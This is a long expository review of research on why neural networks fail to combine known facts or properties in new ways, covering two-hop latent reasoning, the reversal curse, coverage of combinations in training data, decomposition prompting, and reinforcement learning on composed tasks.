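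### What the training data have to contain

Pruthi and colleagues summarise earlier theoretical work on when a network can handle new combinations. Each part has to occur in training in every position where the test will use it, and the combinations have to be varied enough. A small calculation with the plates and stop lights shows why variety matters.

Suppose a model gives each picture a score that is the sum of one number for the object and one for the colour, and answers "red" if the score is positive and "green" if it is negative. Training requires a score of −5 for green plates and +5 for red stop lights:

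u(plate) + w(green) = −5

u(stop light) + w(red) = 5

These equations don't determine the score of a red plate, u(plate) + w(red). A model that relies only on colour gives +5, which is right, while one that relies only on the object gives −5, which is wrong. Both fit the training data perfectly. A model that starts with all numbers at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error would divide the weight evenly between colour and object, which gives a score of 0.

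If the training data also include red cups (+5) and green cups (−5), then w(red) − w(green) must be 10, because the object is the same in both cases. A red plate must therefore score −5 + 10 = 5. The cups make it possible to separate colour from object, as do the spheres in CoGenT, which come in all eight colours. CoGenT's training data contain enough information to handle the new combinations, yet the best of the original models still got about half of the colour questions wrong.

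One possible reason is that a real network can also learn each pair as a unit. If the model in the example has an extra number for each combination of object and colour, training puts part of the green plate's score into the number for "green plate", which doesn't add to the score of a red plate. With the same training data, including the cups, a red plate then scores 2 instead of 5.

The answer is still right but easier to overturn. If we read the scores as log odds, a score of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 for "red", and a score of 2 means about 7 to 1. A prior of 10 to 1 in favour of "green" would reverse the second answer but not the first.

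## Why can a model know two facts and still fail to combine them?

A model often fails because it can retrieve the second fact only when the question names that fact's subject. The question "Where was Ann's mother born?" needs two atomic facts, or single stored relations: Ann's mother is Beth, and Beth was born in Cairo. The question doesn't name Beth, the bridge entity, so the model has to work out who she is and then look up her birthplace. Small networks usually manage the first step, but they fail at the second if training never required them to look up that fact in the middle of a computation.

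The tests in this section require the model to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. At each word, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, drawing also on the hidden states of earlier words. The model therefore has to retrieve both facts in a single pass through the layers. If it could write "Beth" first, the name would become part of the input, and the model could start again from the first layer.

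### Two-hop questions in an invented world

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world, so they knew exactly which facts the models had seen and in what form. The world had 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to randomly chosen others, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The training set included all of these facts, plus about 274,000 two-hop questions that used only 38,000 of them (7.2 questions per fact). We can call those 38,000 facts "combined" and the other 2,000 "isolated", because the models saw the isolated facts only by themselves during training.

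One test asked new questions that joined two combined facts, and another asked questions that joined two isolated facts. Both tests use held-out combinations, meaning the model has seen each fact but never the pair. The relations are random, so each entity is the answer to about 20 atomic facts, and no answer is a good guess. Answer frequencies therefore can't explain a difference between the tests.

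Wang and colleagues trained a model that got over 99% of its training data right after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new pairs of facts that it had seen combined with other facts in training. They kept training, and accuracy on these pairs rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". On pairs of facts that the model had only seen on their own, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

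The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to atomic facts. With 18 questions per combined fact instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on new pairs before it had fully fit the training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio didn't shorten the delay, and neither more data nor larger models helped with isolated facts.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. If it memorises every training answer, it must store about 314,000 items, made up of 40,000 atomic facts and 274,000 two-hop answers. If it combines facts instead, it needs at most two copies of the 40,000 atomic facts. The model memorises the answers first, but weight decay, a standard method that keeps parameters small, gradually pushes it towards combining facts because that requires less storage. In line with this explanation, stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

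To find out why the model needs two copies of a fact, the researchers swapped individual hidden states for those from other questions and checked whether the answer changed. They also converted hidden states directly into word probabilities, a method called the logit lens. After grokking, the lower five of the eight layers retrieved the first fact and produced the bridge entity, and the upper three retrieved the second fact. The model therefore needs Beth's birthplace in its lower layers to answer "Where was Beth born?", and again in its upper layers to answer the question about Ann's mother. An isolated fact is stored only in the lower layers, because no training question requires it in the upper ones.

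The same kind of network can use isolated facts in a task that doesn't need a second copy of them. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to say whether one entity was younger than, older than, or the same age as another. They kept 10% of the facts out of all training comparisons. After long training, the model compared entities correctly using these isolated facts too. Comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The model retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers, which also store the isolated facts, and the upper layers only had to compare them.

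### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

The failed test joined two isolated facts, so it couldn't show which of them was the problem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same numbers of entities and facts and tested all four pairings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a standard transformer and for a looped one, which uses the same layers twice.

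| First fact (Ann's mother) | Second fact (Beth's birthplace) | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80 | 97 |
| Combined | Isolated | almost 0 | 97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0 | 84 |

The standard model could usually answer if only the fact about Ann's mother was isolated, but it almost always failed if the fact about Beth's birthplace was isolated.

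Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the model represents the bridge entity consistently. They took the hidden state for Beth after layer 5 from a different fact, such as "Carl's boss is Beth", and inserted it while the model was processing the question about Ann's mother. If the model still gives Beth's birthplace, it must represent her similarly in both contexts. Early in training, this swap rarely worked. It began to work with hidden states from combined facts around when accuracy rose on new pairs of combined facts. Later it also worked with hidden states from isolated facts, as accuracy improved on questions whose first fact was isolated. Inserting random noise instead lowered accuracy, so the answer depends on this hidden state. The matching times are only a correlation, but they suggest that the model can find the bridge entity even from an isolated fact.

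The remaining problem must then be in the second lookup. When the model answers the direct question "Where was Beth born?", its lower layers have already retrieved "Cairo" by layer 5, so the upper layers may only have to turn a ready answer into output. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, which looks for a single matrix W such that

h_final ≈ W h₅

where h₅ is the hidden state after layer 5 and h_final is the one after the last layer. For direct questions, the matrix predicted the final state almost perfectly, even for examples they hadn't used to fit it. The upper layers therefore seem to apply the same simple conversion to every answer. For two-hop questions the fit was clearly worse, because the upper layers still had to bring together the bridge entity and the second relation.

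A linear fit is indirect evidence, so the researchers also blocked the flow of information between words in three layers at a time. In direct questions, blocking access to "Beth" in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy. In two-hop questions, doing the same to the bridge entity reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Training on "Beth was born in Cairo" thus teaches the upper layers to output an answer the lower layers have found, but does not teach them to find it.

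If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers the isolated facts should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by feeding hidden states for an entity and a relation straight into layer 6 and training the layers from there on to give the right answer. They used only isolated atomic facts, with no additional two-hop questions. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed. This is stronger evidence than the probe because the experiment changes the supposed cause.

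In a variant of this training, Zhang and colleagues fed the upper layers the entities and relations in the form in which they enter the network. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for a combined fact followed by an isolated one, but it reached only about 4% for two isolated facts and fell from over 80% to about 6% for an isolated fact followed by a combined one. The researchers suspect that learning the same facts in two forms interfered with the model's representation of the bridge entity.

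### Using the same layers twice

A looped model doesn't need a second copy of a fact. It runs four layers twice instead of running eight different layers once, so any fact stored in those four layers is available for both lookups. Wang and colleagues had already found that such a model learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than facts it had seen combined in training.

The looped model in the table did well on all four pairings. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report lower scores for this design, about 80% when only the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are. Looped models with more layers did better, but one with only four layers in total scored about 10% on pairs of isolated facts. On natural-language questions built from the Wikidata5M database, the looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

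For looping to work, the second pass also has to recognise the bridge entity. A name in the question enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, but the bridge entity reaches the second pass as a hidden state that the first pass computed. Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden state for the bridge entity after layer 5 with the one for the same entity after layer 1, where it had entered as a word. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. Using the same layers twice had made the model represent its own intermediate result much like a word in the input.

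### Three conditions for a looped model

Looping alone doesn't always produce this result. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a world of two separate groups, each with 500 entities and 5,000 atomic facts. Training included all 10,000 facts, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first group only. The main test used two-hop questions about the second group, whose facts were all isolated (never used in a two-hop training sentence).

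None of the three models tested answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second group. The models were a standard eight-layer transformer, a looped one, and DiscoLoop, a looped model that also feeds its predicted words back into its hidden states between the two passes. This result is consistent with the earlier ones, because training had only 2 two-hop sentences per fact in the first group, compared with 7.2 for Zhang and colleagues and 12.6 in Wang and colleagues' looped experiment. All three models also stayed below 32% on new questions about the first group, so they had hardly learned to combine facts. Doubling the number of two-hop sentences didn't help the standard model or the looped one with the second group.

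Answer frequencies change here, unlike in the earlier experiments. No entity from the second group is the answer to a two-hop training question, although each can be the answer to an atomic one. A model could therefore have learned not to give these entities as answers to two-hop questions. But a model can overcome this, because another design got nearly all of the questions right after training on the same sentences.

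Zhang and Chen call this design Baton. Between the two passes, it converts a hidden state h back into the form of an input word:

φ(h) = Σ q(v | h) W_v

The vector φ(h) is the average of the embeddings W_v of all words v in the vocabulary, weighted by q(v | h), the probability that the model gives to v as the next word. If the model gives "Beth" a probability of 0.99, φ(h) is almost exactly the embedding of "Beth". Baton puts φ(h) in a separate slot that later positions in the sentence can read during the second pass. When trained only on answers, the two best of the three Baton versions averaged 99% or more.

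From these successes and failures, Zhang and Chen derived three conditions for combining isolated facts:

1. Both lookups use the computation that answers atomic facts.
2. The bridge entity enters the second lookup as its word embedding, just as "Beth" does in "Beth was born in Cairo".
3. At the position where the model gives its answer, the second pass can't read the answer that the first pass computed.

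The standard transformer does not meet the first condition because its upper layers would need their own copy of each fact. The looped baseline does not meet the second because it passes on the bridge entity only as a hidden state. DiscoLoop does not meet the third because its first pass can memorise the answers to the training questions and its second pass can copy them, so training no longer teaches it to look up the second fact.

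Conditions derived from failures researchers have already seen will naturally fit those failures, so the experiments in which Zhang and Chen changed one condition at a time matter more. They predicted in advance that Baton would fail if its slot held a hidden state instead of an embedding. With that change, average accuracy at the end of training fell from 99% to 2%, even though the model still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of questions. In the weakest version of Baton, which breaks the third condition, preventing the copying raised final accuracy from 29% to 80%.

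DiscoLoop also improved when Zhang and Chen removed its feedback at the answer position. With this change, it reached 97% and 100% accuracy in two runs on a simpler format without function words. DiscoLoop's developers had reported nearly perfect accuracy without the change, and Zhang and Chen couldn't find out why their results differed. The second condition also needs qualification, since Zhang and colleagues' looped model succeeded without explicit embeddings. With more two-hop training questions, a model can apparently learn to make its hidden states similar enough to its inputs.

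Results from small pretrained models provide some support for the second condition. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had a model generate short thoughts while reading a question, then turned them into embeddings and added them to the words that followed. On a two-hop test, this method scored 54.9%, compared with 33.5% for direct answers and 33.7% for a method that feeds back hidden states. The model still generates words internally, so the test doesn't strictly exclude intermediate steps. The model also learned what each thought should be from written examples, which may account for some of the gain.

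### Training on answers only or on every token

In most of these experiments, the loss depended only on the answer. Language models normally learn to predict every token (a word or part of a word), including those in the question. Zhang and Chen compared the two kinds of training on the same sentences.

When trained on answers only, Baton-Q₀, the most reliable version, both peaked and ended at 99% on questions about the second group. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average and fell to 49% by the end. The final scores of the six runs ranged from 14% to 86%.

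Another version, Baton-H, peaked at 100% accuracy, then fell to zero. When trained on every token, it has to produce the bridge entity at the same position where it must predict the next word of the question. In "Ann's mother's birthplace is Cairo", the model needs to identify Ann's mother, Beth, after "Ann's mother's", but it is trained to predict "birthplace" there. When Zhang and Chen removed only this training target, the average peak rose to 93%, but accuracy later fell to 6%.

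Word frequencies might explain the decline. Any of Beth's ten relations could follow "Ann's mother's", but only about two do in the training sentences. A model can therefore lower its loss by memorising which ones do, and this might displace the more general solution. To test this, Zhang and Chen changed the targets for words that the context doesn't determine. The table gives Baton-Q₀'s average accuracy, in per cent, on questions about the second group.

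| Target for words that the context doesn't determine | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| The word in the training sentence | 78 | 49 |
| All words, weighted by their training frequencies | 93 | 73 |
| All possible words, treating all entities alike | 93 | 58 |
| None (training on answers only) | 99 | 99 |

Accuracy declined even with the targets in the third row, which give no reward for memorising which relations occurred in training, so this memorisation can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and Chen kept these targets for atomic sentences but used only the answer as a target in two-hop sentences, final accuracy was at least 99% in every run.

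The model retained the facts during the decline. At the end of training, it answered every atomic question about the second group correctly, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so the problem arose mainly in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen don't know the cause. Their models had only about 3 million parameters and learned a single sentence format. Models that encoded word positions differently and trained only on answers also lost accuracy in most runs, falling to 82% on average.

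### New facts in large language models

Researchers can't easily tell which facts a large language model has seen only separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also contained the two-hop question, which requires combining both facts, and its answer. For the other 243, the models learned each fact separately, in 30 different phrasings.

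The models could recall the individual facts, and they usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the correct city was about as likely as a random one. Both facts in these questions are isolated, so the result agrees with the experiments on small networks.

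Storing the second fact in a later layer than the first isn't enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues forced this order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the spouses and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but it didn't help. Even without this training, if the order were random, the second fact would come too early to be used in only about half of the pairs, and the rest should have worked. They suspect that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is about to output the name than when the name is an input. They didn't test this directly, but it is close to Zhang and Chen's second condition.

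Training the model to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer also failed. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The results were better when only the first fact was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for instance, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones, such as who created Scala, but answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have scored about 65%.

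Balesni and colleagues don't explain why one familiar fact helps so much. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it may help because web text probably uses facts about Scala in many combinations. Their experiments also showed that an isolated fact did less harm when it came first. The decisive test would be to make the second fact new, but Balesni and colleagues made only the first one new.

The models also did better than chance when both facts were in the same training document, but in that case they may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing, without using Hay.

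Natural questions can allow the same shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same text, or it may guess the United States because it is a common answer. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without this precaution, a model may answer a two-hop question correctly by favoring a common answer rather than by combining the two facts.

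More recent models can combine some well-known facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports results on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that needed two facts and 34% of those that needed three, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. But these facts appear in many contexts, so the results don't show whether the models could use a second fact they had learned in isolation.

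### When the prompt contains both facts

If the prompt contains both facts, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its parameters, so it doesn't matter which layers store them. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered two-hop questions better than chance in this setting without any fine-tuning, even with ten unrelated pairs of facts in the prompt.

Some models of the same size still struggle with this. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters after training on a trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. For example, given "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The years were random, so a model couldn't rely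 on a common answer, but it could score 33.3% by guessing one of the three years in the prompt.

All the models scored within 5 points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. The difficulty must therefore come from the additional step of finding out that Bob was born in the same year as Ann before searching the prompt for Ann's year.

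These models were trained only on the web text, and on about a fifteenth as many tokens as Llama 3.1 8B. This may help explain why Llama did better in Balesni and colleagues' test, although the questions also differed. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill.

### Facts learned in only one direction

A model can also fail on a single fact if the question reverses the order in which the fact appeared in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that were exactly right.

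| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the training text put Daphne Barrington's name first, the model could often describe her but never named her when asked who had directed the film. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Using larger models, training on 30 phrasings of each fact, and adding other facts in both orders didn't help. The model could answer the question if the prompt contained the fact.

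Her name is an unseen answer because it occurs in training only as the subject of a sentence. As with two-hop questions, the model can use the fact only in the way that training required. It can go from the name to the film but not from the film to the name, just as a small network can retrieve Beth's birthplace from the word "Beth" but not from its own intermediate result.

The two problems can also occur together. If a model has only read that "the city where Beth was born is Cairo", it may still recall her birthplace, because "Beth" comes first. If it has only read that "Cairo is the birthplace of Beth", it may fail even after it has identified her as Ann's mother. Writing out the steps may not help in that case, because the model can't answer "Where was Beth born?" when asked directly either.

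Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. A preference for common answers can't explain this, because the celebrity is usually more famous than the parent. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training text.

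The usual training method, predicting each word from the preceding ones, is at least part of the cause. If the training text gives a name and then a description, the model learns to produce the description from the name but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns this way, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. On a test with invented names and descriptions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

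Changing the training text can also help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. With the same computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models with ordinary training. Collecting more text is less effective because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction even in trillions of tokens.

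## What training data and ways of answering help with new combinations?

Training on many different combinations helps most and makes models far better at handling new ones. Adding more examples of the same few combinations helps little. Writing out intermediate steps can break an unfamiliar question into several familiar ones, and training on composed tasks teaches models to use the result of one step in the next. All of these methods work only if the model already knows the parts being combined.

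### How many combinations does a model have to see?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on images that vary in two properties, such as shape and colour. If each property has n values, there are n² combinations, and the training set contains k combinations for each value. With ten shapes, ten colours and k = 2, a network sees every shape in two colours and every colour on two shapes, which makes 20 of the 100 combinations. It then has to name both properties of objects from the other 80.

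Accuracy on unseen combinations depended heavily on the share of combinations included in the training data. With less than 10%, the networks did no better than guessing. With 25–75%, they reached 60–80% accuracy, and with more than 75%, they passed 90% on most datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

They also increased the number of training images fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60–80 points lower than on familiar ones. But each value occurred in only one combination. If every 3 in training is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can name both the digit and the colour from the colour alone, and more red 3s won't correct this. The experiment shows that more images can't make up for a complete lack of variety, but it is weak evidence about what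 they would do if training covered a moderate share of the combinations.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger datasets and larger networks were enough for generalizing to new combinations, but only when the training tasks sufficiently covered the range of possible tasks. This result can be reconciled with the previous one if scale helps a network use variety that is already in the data.

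The number of parts matters for learning new combinations, as does the share of combinations used in training. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a simulation in which a robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Every condition used a third of the possible combinations for learning. Success on new commands was 85.1% with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The larger vocabulary gave the robot many more contrasts to learn from, since a third of its combinations is 60 commands, compared with 16 for the smaller one.

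Coverage seems to help because it leads networks to represent the parts separately. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely a network's internal features for an object matched a sum of one vector for each property:

f(red plate) ≈ u(plate) + w(red)

If this holds exactly, we can calculate the features of a red plate from three other objects, as f(green plate) + f(red cup) − f(green cup). Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such features and vectors that are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. But their networks developed a strongly additive structure only after seeing more than 75% of the combinations. The proof therefore covers training a classifier on features that are already good, and most of the variety is needed to learn those features. Redhardt and colleagues likewise found that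 when networks succeeded on new combinations, a linear readout could recover the parts of a task from their hidden states.

Large pretrained vision models have some of this structure. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the additive model to features from CLIP and DINOv2, using two combinations per value, the better vision model exceeded 90% on some properties in every dataset but did much worse on others. Web data alone doesn't supply all the missing combinations. Many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

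### Which combinations are missing?

Two training sets with equal variety can still differ in how closely they resemble the test. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets to measure this. Suppose small blue cubes are missing from training. In an easy split, training still includes small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls, so every pair of properties is familiar. In a hard split, small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects are all missing, so no training object shares more than one property with a small blue cube.

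On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when each test object shared at least two properties with a training object, but they did poorly when some shared only one. A model can pass the easier test by learning "small cube" as a unit and adding the colour, so passing it doesn't prove that the model treats size and shape separately. No model did well when the test contained property values that were absent from training. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall pattern, so these models didn't show the delayed improvement that small transformers show on two-hop questions.

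Pretraining on photographs usually lowered accuracy in Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, but Uselis and colleagues found that it helped. One difference is that Uselis and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of the fixed pretrained features, while Camposampiero and colleagues kept training the whole network, which may have overwritten useful features.

Network design made a large difference. In an ordinary network, one set of layers serves all properties, so learning about colour also changes the features used for shape. Training a separate network for each property prevents this, but with three to six properties it adds 300–600% to the number of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues' Attribute Invariant Networks separate only the first layer and the final classifier and share everything in between, which adds 6–16%. For four of the datasets, the table gives the percentage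 of unseen combinations for which a network named every property correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

The design saves parameters but not much computation, because the shared layers have to run once for every property. It also requires a fixed list of properties and a label for each of them in every training image. Questions about ordinary photographs don't come with such a list. Separate layers also don't stop a network from using colour to name a shape. If all the cubes in training are blue, the network can still use "blue" as a clue to "cube".

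### Splitting a question into familiar parts

A model that answers in words can also avoid the new combination by writing out the facts one at a time. Suppose a model has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cairo, but has never combined the two facts. If it first writes "Ann's mother is Beth", it then only has to complete "Beth was born in", which appeared in its training data. Both steps are familiar, so the model no longer needs a second copy of Beth's birthplace in its later layers. This explains why Balesni and colleagues' models needed a chain of thought to combine invented facts that they had learned separately.

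Each written step can still go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it answers about 90% of two-step questions correctly and about 60% of ten-step questions. A chain of thought also can't supply a fact the model can't recall in the direction the question requires.

Least-to-most prompting makes the splitting explicit. The prompt contains a few solved examples that show how to divide a question into parts. The model then solves the parts from the simplest to the most complex, and each solution becomes part of the prompt for the next one. In CFQ, the dataset of questions about films and people, the model has to produce a database query. For "Who directed Inception and married a producer of Goldfinger?", it could build the query like this:

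1. "A producer of Goldfinger" becomes "y produced Goldfinger".
2. "Married a producer of Goldfinger" becomes "x married y, and y produced Goldfinger".
3. The whole question becomes "x directed Inception, x married y, and y produced Goldfinger".

The examples may never have combined directing, marrying and producing, but at each step the model adds only one familiar relation to a query it has already written. This should also prevent the most common error on CFQ, which is leaving out part of the query. Prompting methods of this kind can outscore Fu and Liu's fine-tuned Llama model on CFQ's hard splits.

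Solved examples alone help less. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models made better use of examples in the prompt when translating sentences into formal queries, but smaller fine-tuned models still outscored them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that a model has to recognise that a task is a composition and match each skill to the right step, much of which least-to-most prompting does for it.

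A program can also do the splitting. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that decide what goes into each of a model's prompts. In the paper's preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, a long document stays outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the results. A document eight times as long requires more calls, but each call looks much like the ones in training.

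In one study, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. When the same model had to read everything in one prompt, it often improved faster on the short versions, but less of that gain carried over to the long ones. The strategy also transferred to other subjects, for example from classifying questions to classifying spam.

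Code without extra calls to the model was enough for tasks that a program can solve, such as searching a graph. It wasn't enough for tasks that required understanding every piece of text, which only the model can do. The method therefore depends on finding pieces that the model can already handle reliably. Most of these tests also involve applying a familiar procedure to more text, which is easier than finding a new way to combine unfamiliar steps.

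### Training on single steps or on composed tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on data structures to test whether practice on individual steps is enough for a model to combine them. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3], so the model has to keep track of the intermediate lists.

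One copy of Qwen3-4B trained on single steps and another on composed tasks, with the same number of training steps and a reward only for a correct final answer. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but hardly helped with composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. Each composed example contains more operations, but this extra practice is unlikely to explain the difference on composed tasks, because the two copies did about equally well on single steps.

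The gap was modest when a task repeated one operation and larger when it alternated between insertions and deletions. It was largest when the model had to build a tree and merge results from separate branches. On this task, every version was nearly perfect on single steps, but the version trained on single steps fell to almost zero on longer composed problems. Even the version trained on composed tasks lost much of its accuracy as the trees grew.

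He and colleagues explain the gap with a limit on the probability of failure in a task of T steps:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε, where C = max over c of Σₜ μₜ(c) / q(c)

Here ε is the average error rate on single-step tasks, and c is a situation the model may face, meaning an operation and its input. q(c) is how often the situation occurs in single-step training, and μₜ(c) is how often it occurs at step t of a composed task, provided that all earlier steps were right. If each situation is equally common in both, C equals T, so with an error rate of 1%, the model fails at most 20% of 20-step tasks. If one situation is ten times rarer in single-step training, C can rise to 200, which puts the limit at 200% and makes it useless. A model may therefore be accurate on average and still fail in the situations that composed tasks produce.

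Training on composed tasks also helped when He and colleagues changed the shape of the trees and the density of the graphs in the test problems. It helped only modestly when the problems required a skill missing from training, such as working in several dimensions or extracting the data from a story. Composed training had the same advantage in a small trial with requests that required several calls to software tools. But the experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and excluded models that had already had extensive training in reasoning.

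*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill but usually failed when a problem required both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on linked pairs of problems, where solving one required the answer to the other. On linked groups of three, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy after this training, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

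### Does reinforcement learning create the ability to combine?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, can do more than strengthen combinations that a model could already produce. They taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". Then they trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on compositions of functions that this second stage had left out. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent.

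| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | 15 | under 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

With the third method, the model learned something more general than particular pairs, since neither the tested pairs nor any group of three had occurred in that stage. Before that stage, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it no longer did so, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown. That model's accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from 17%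 to 35%.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent. If so, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts at each problem. It did on the easy problems, but with five functions the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with around 1,000. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found something similar in small models whose entire pretraining data they knew. After reinforcement learning, the models solved new problems that the pretrained models rarely solved even with far more attempts.

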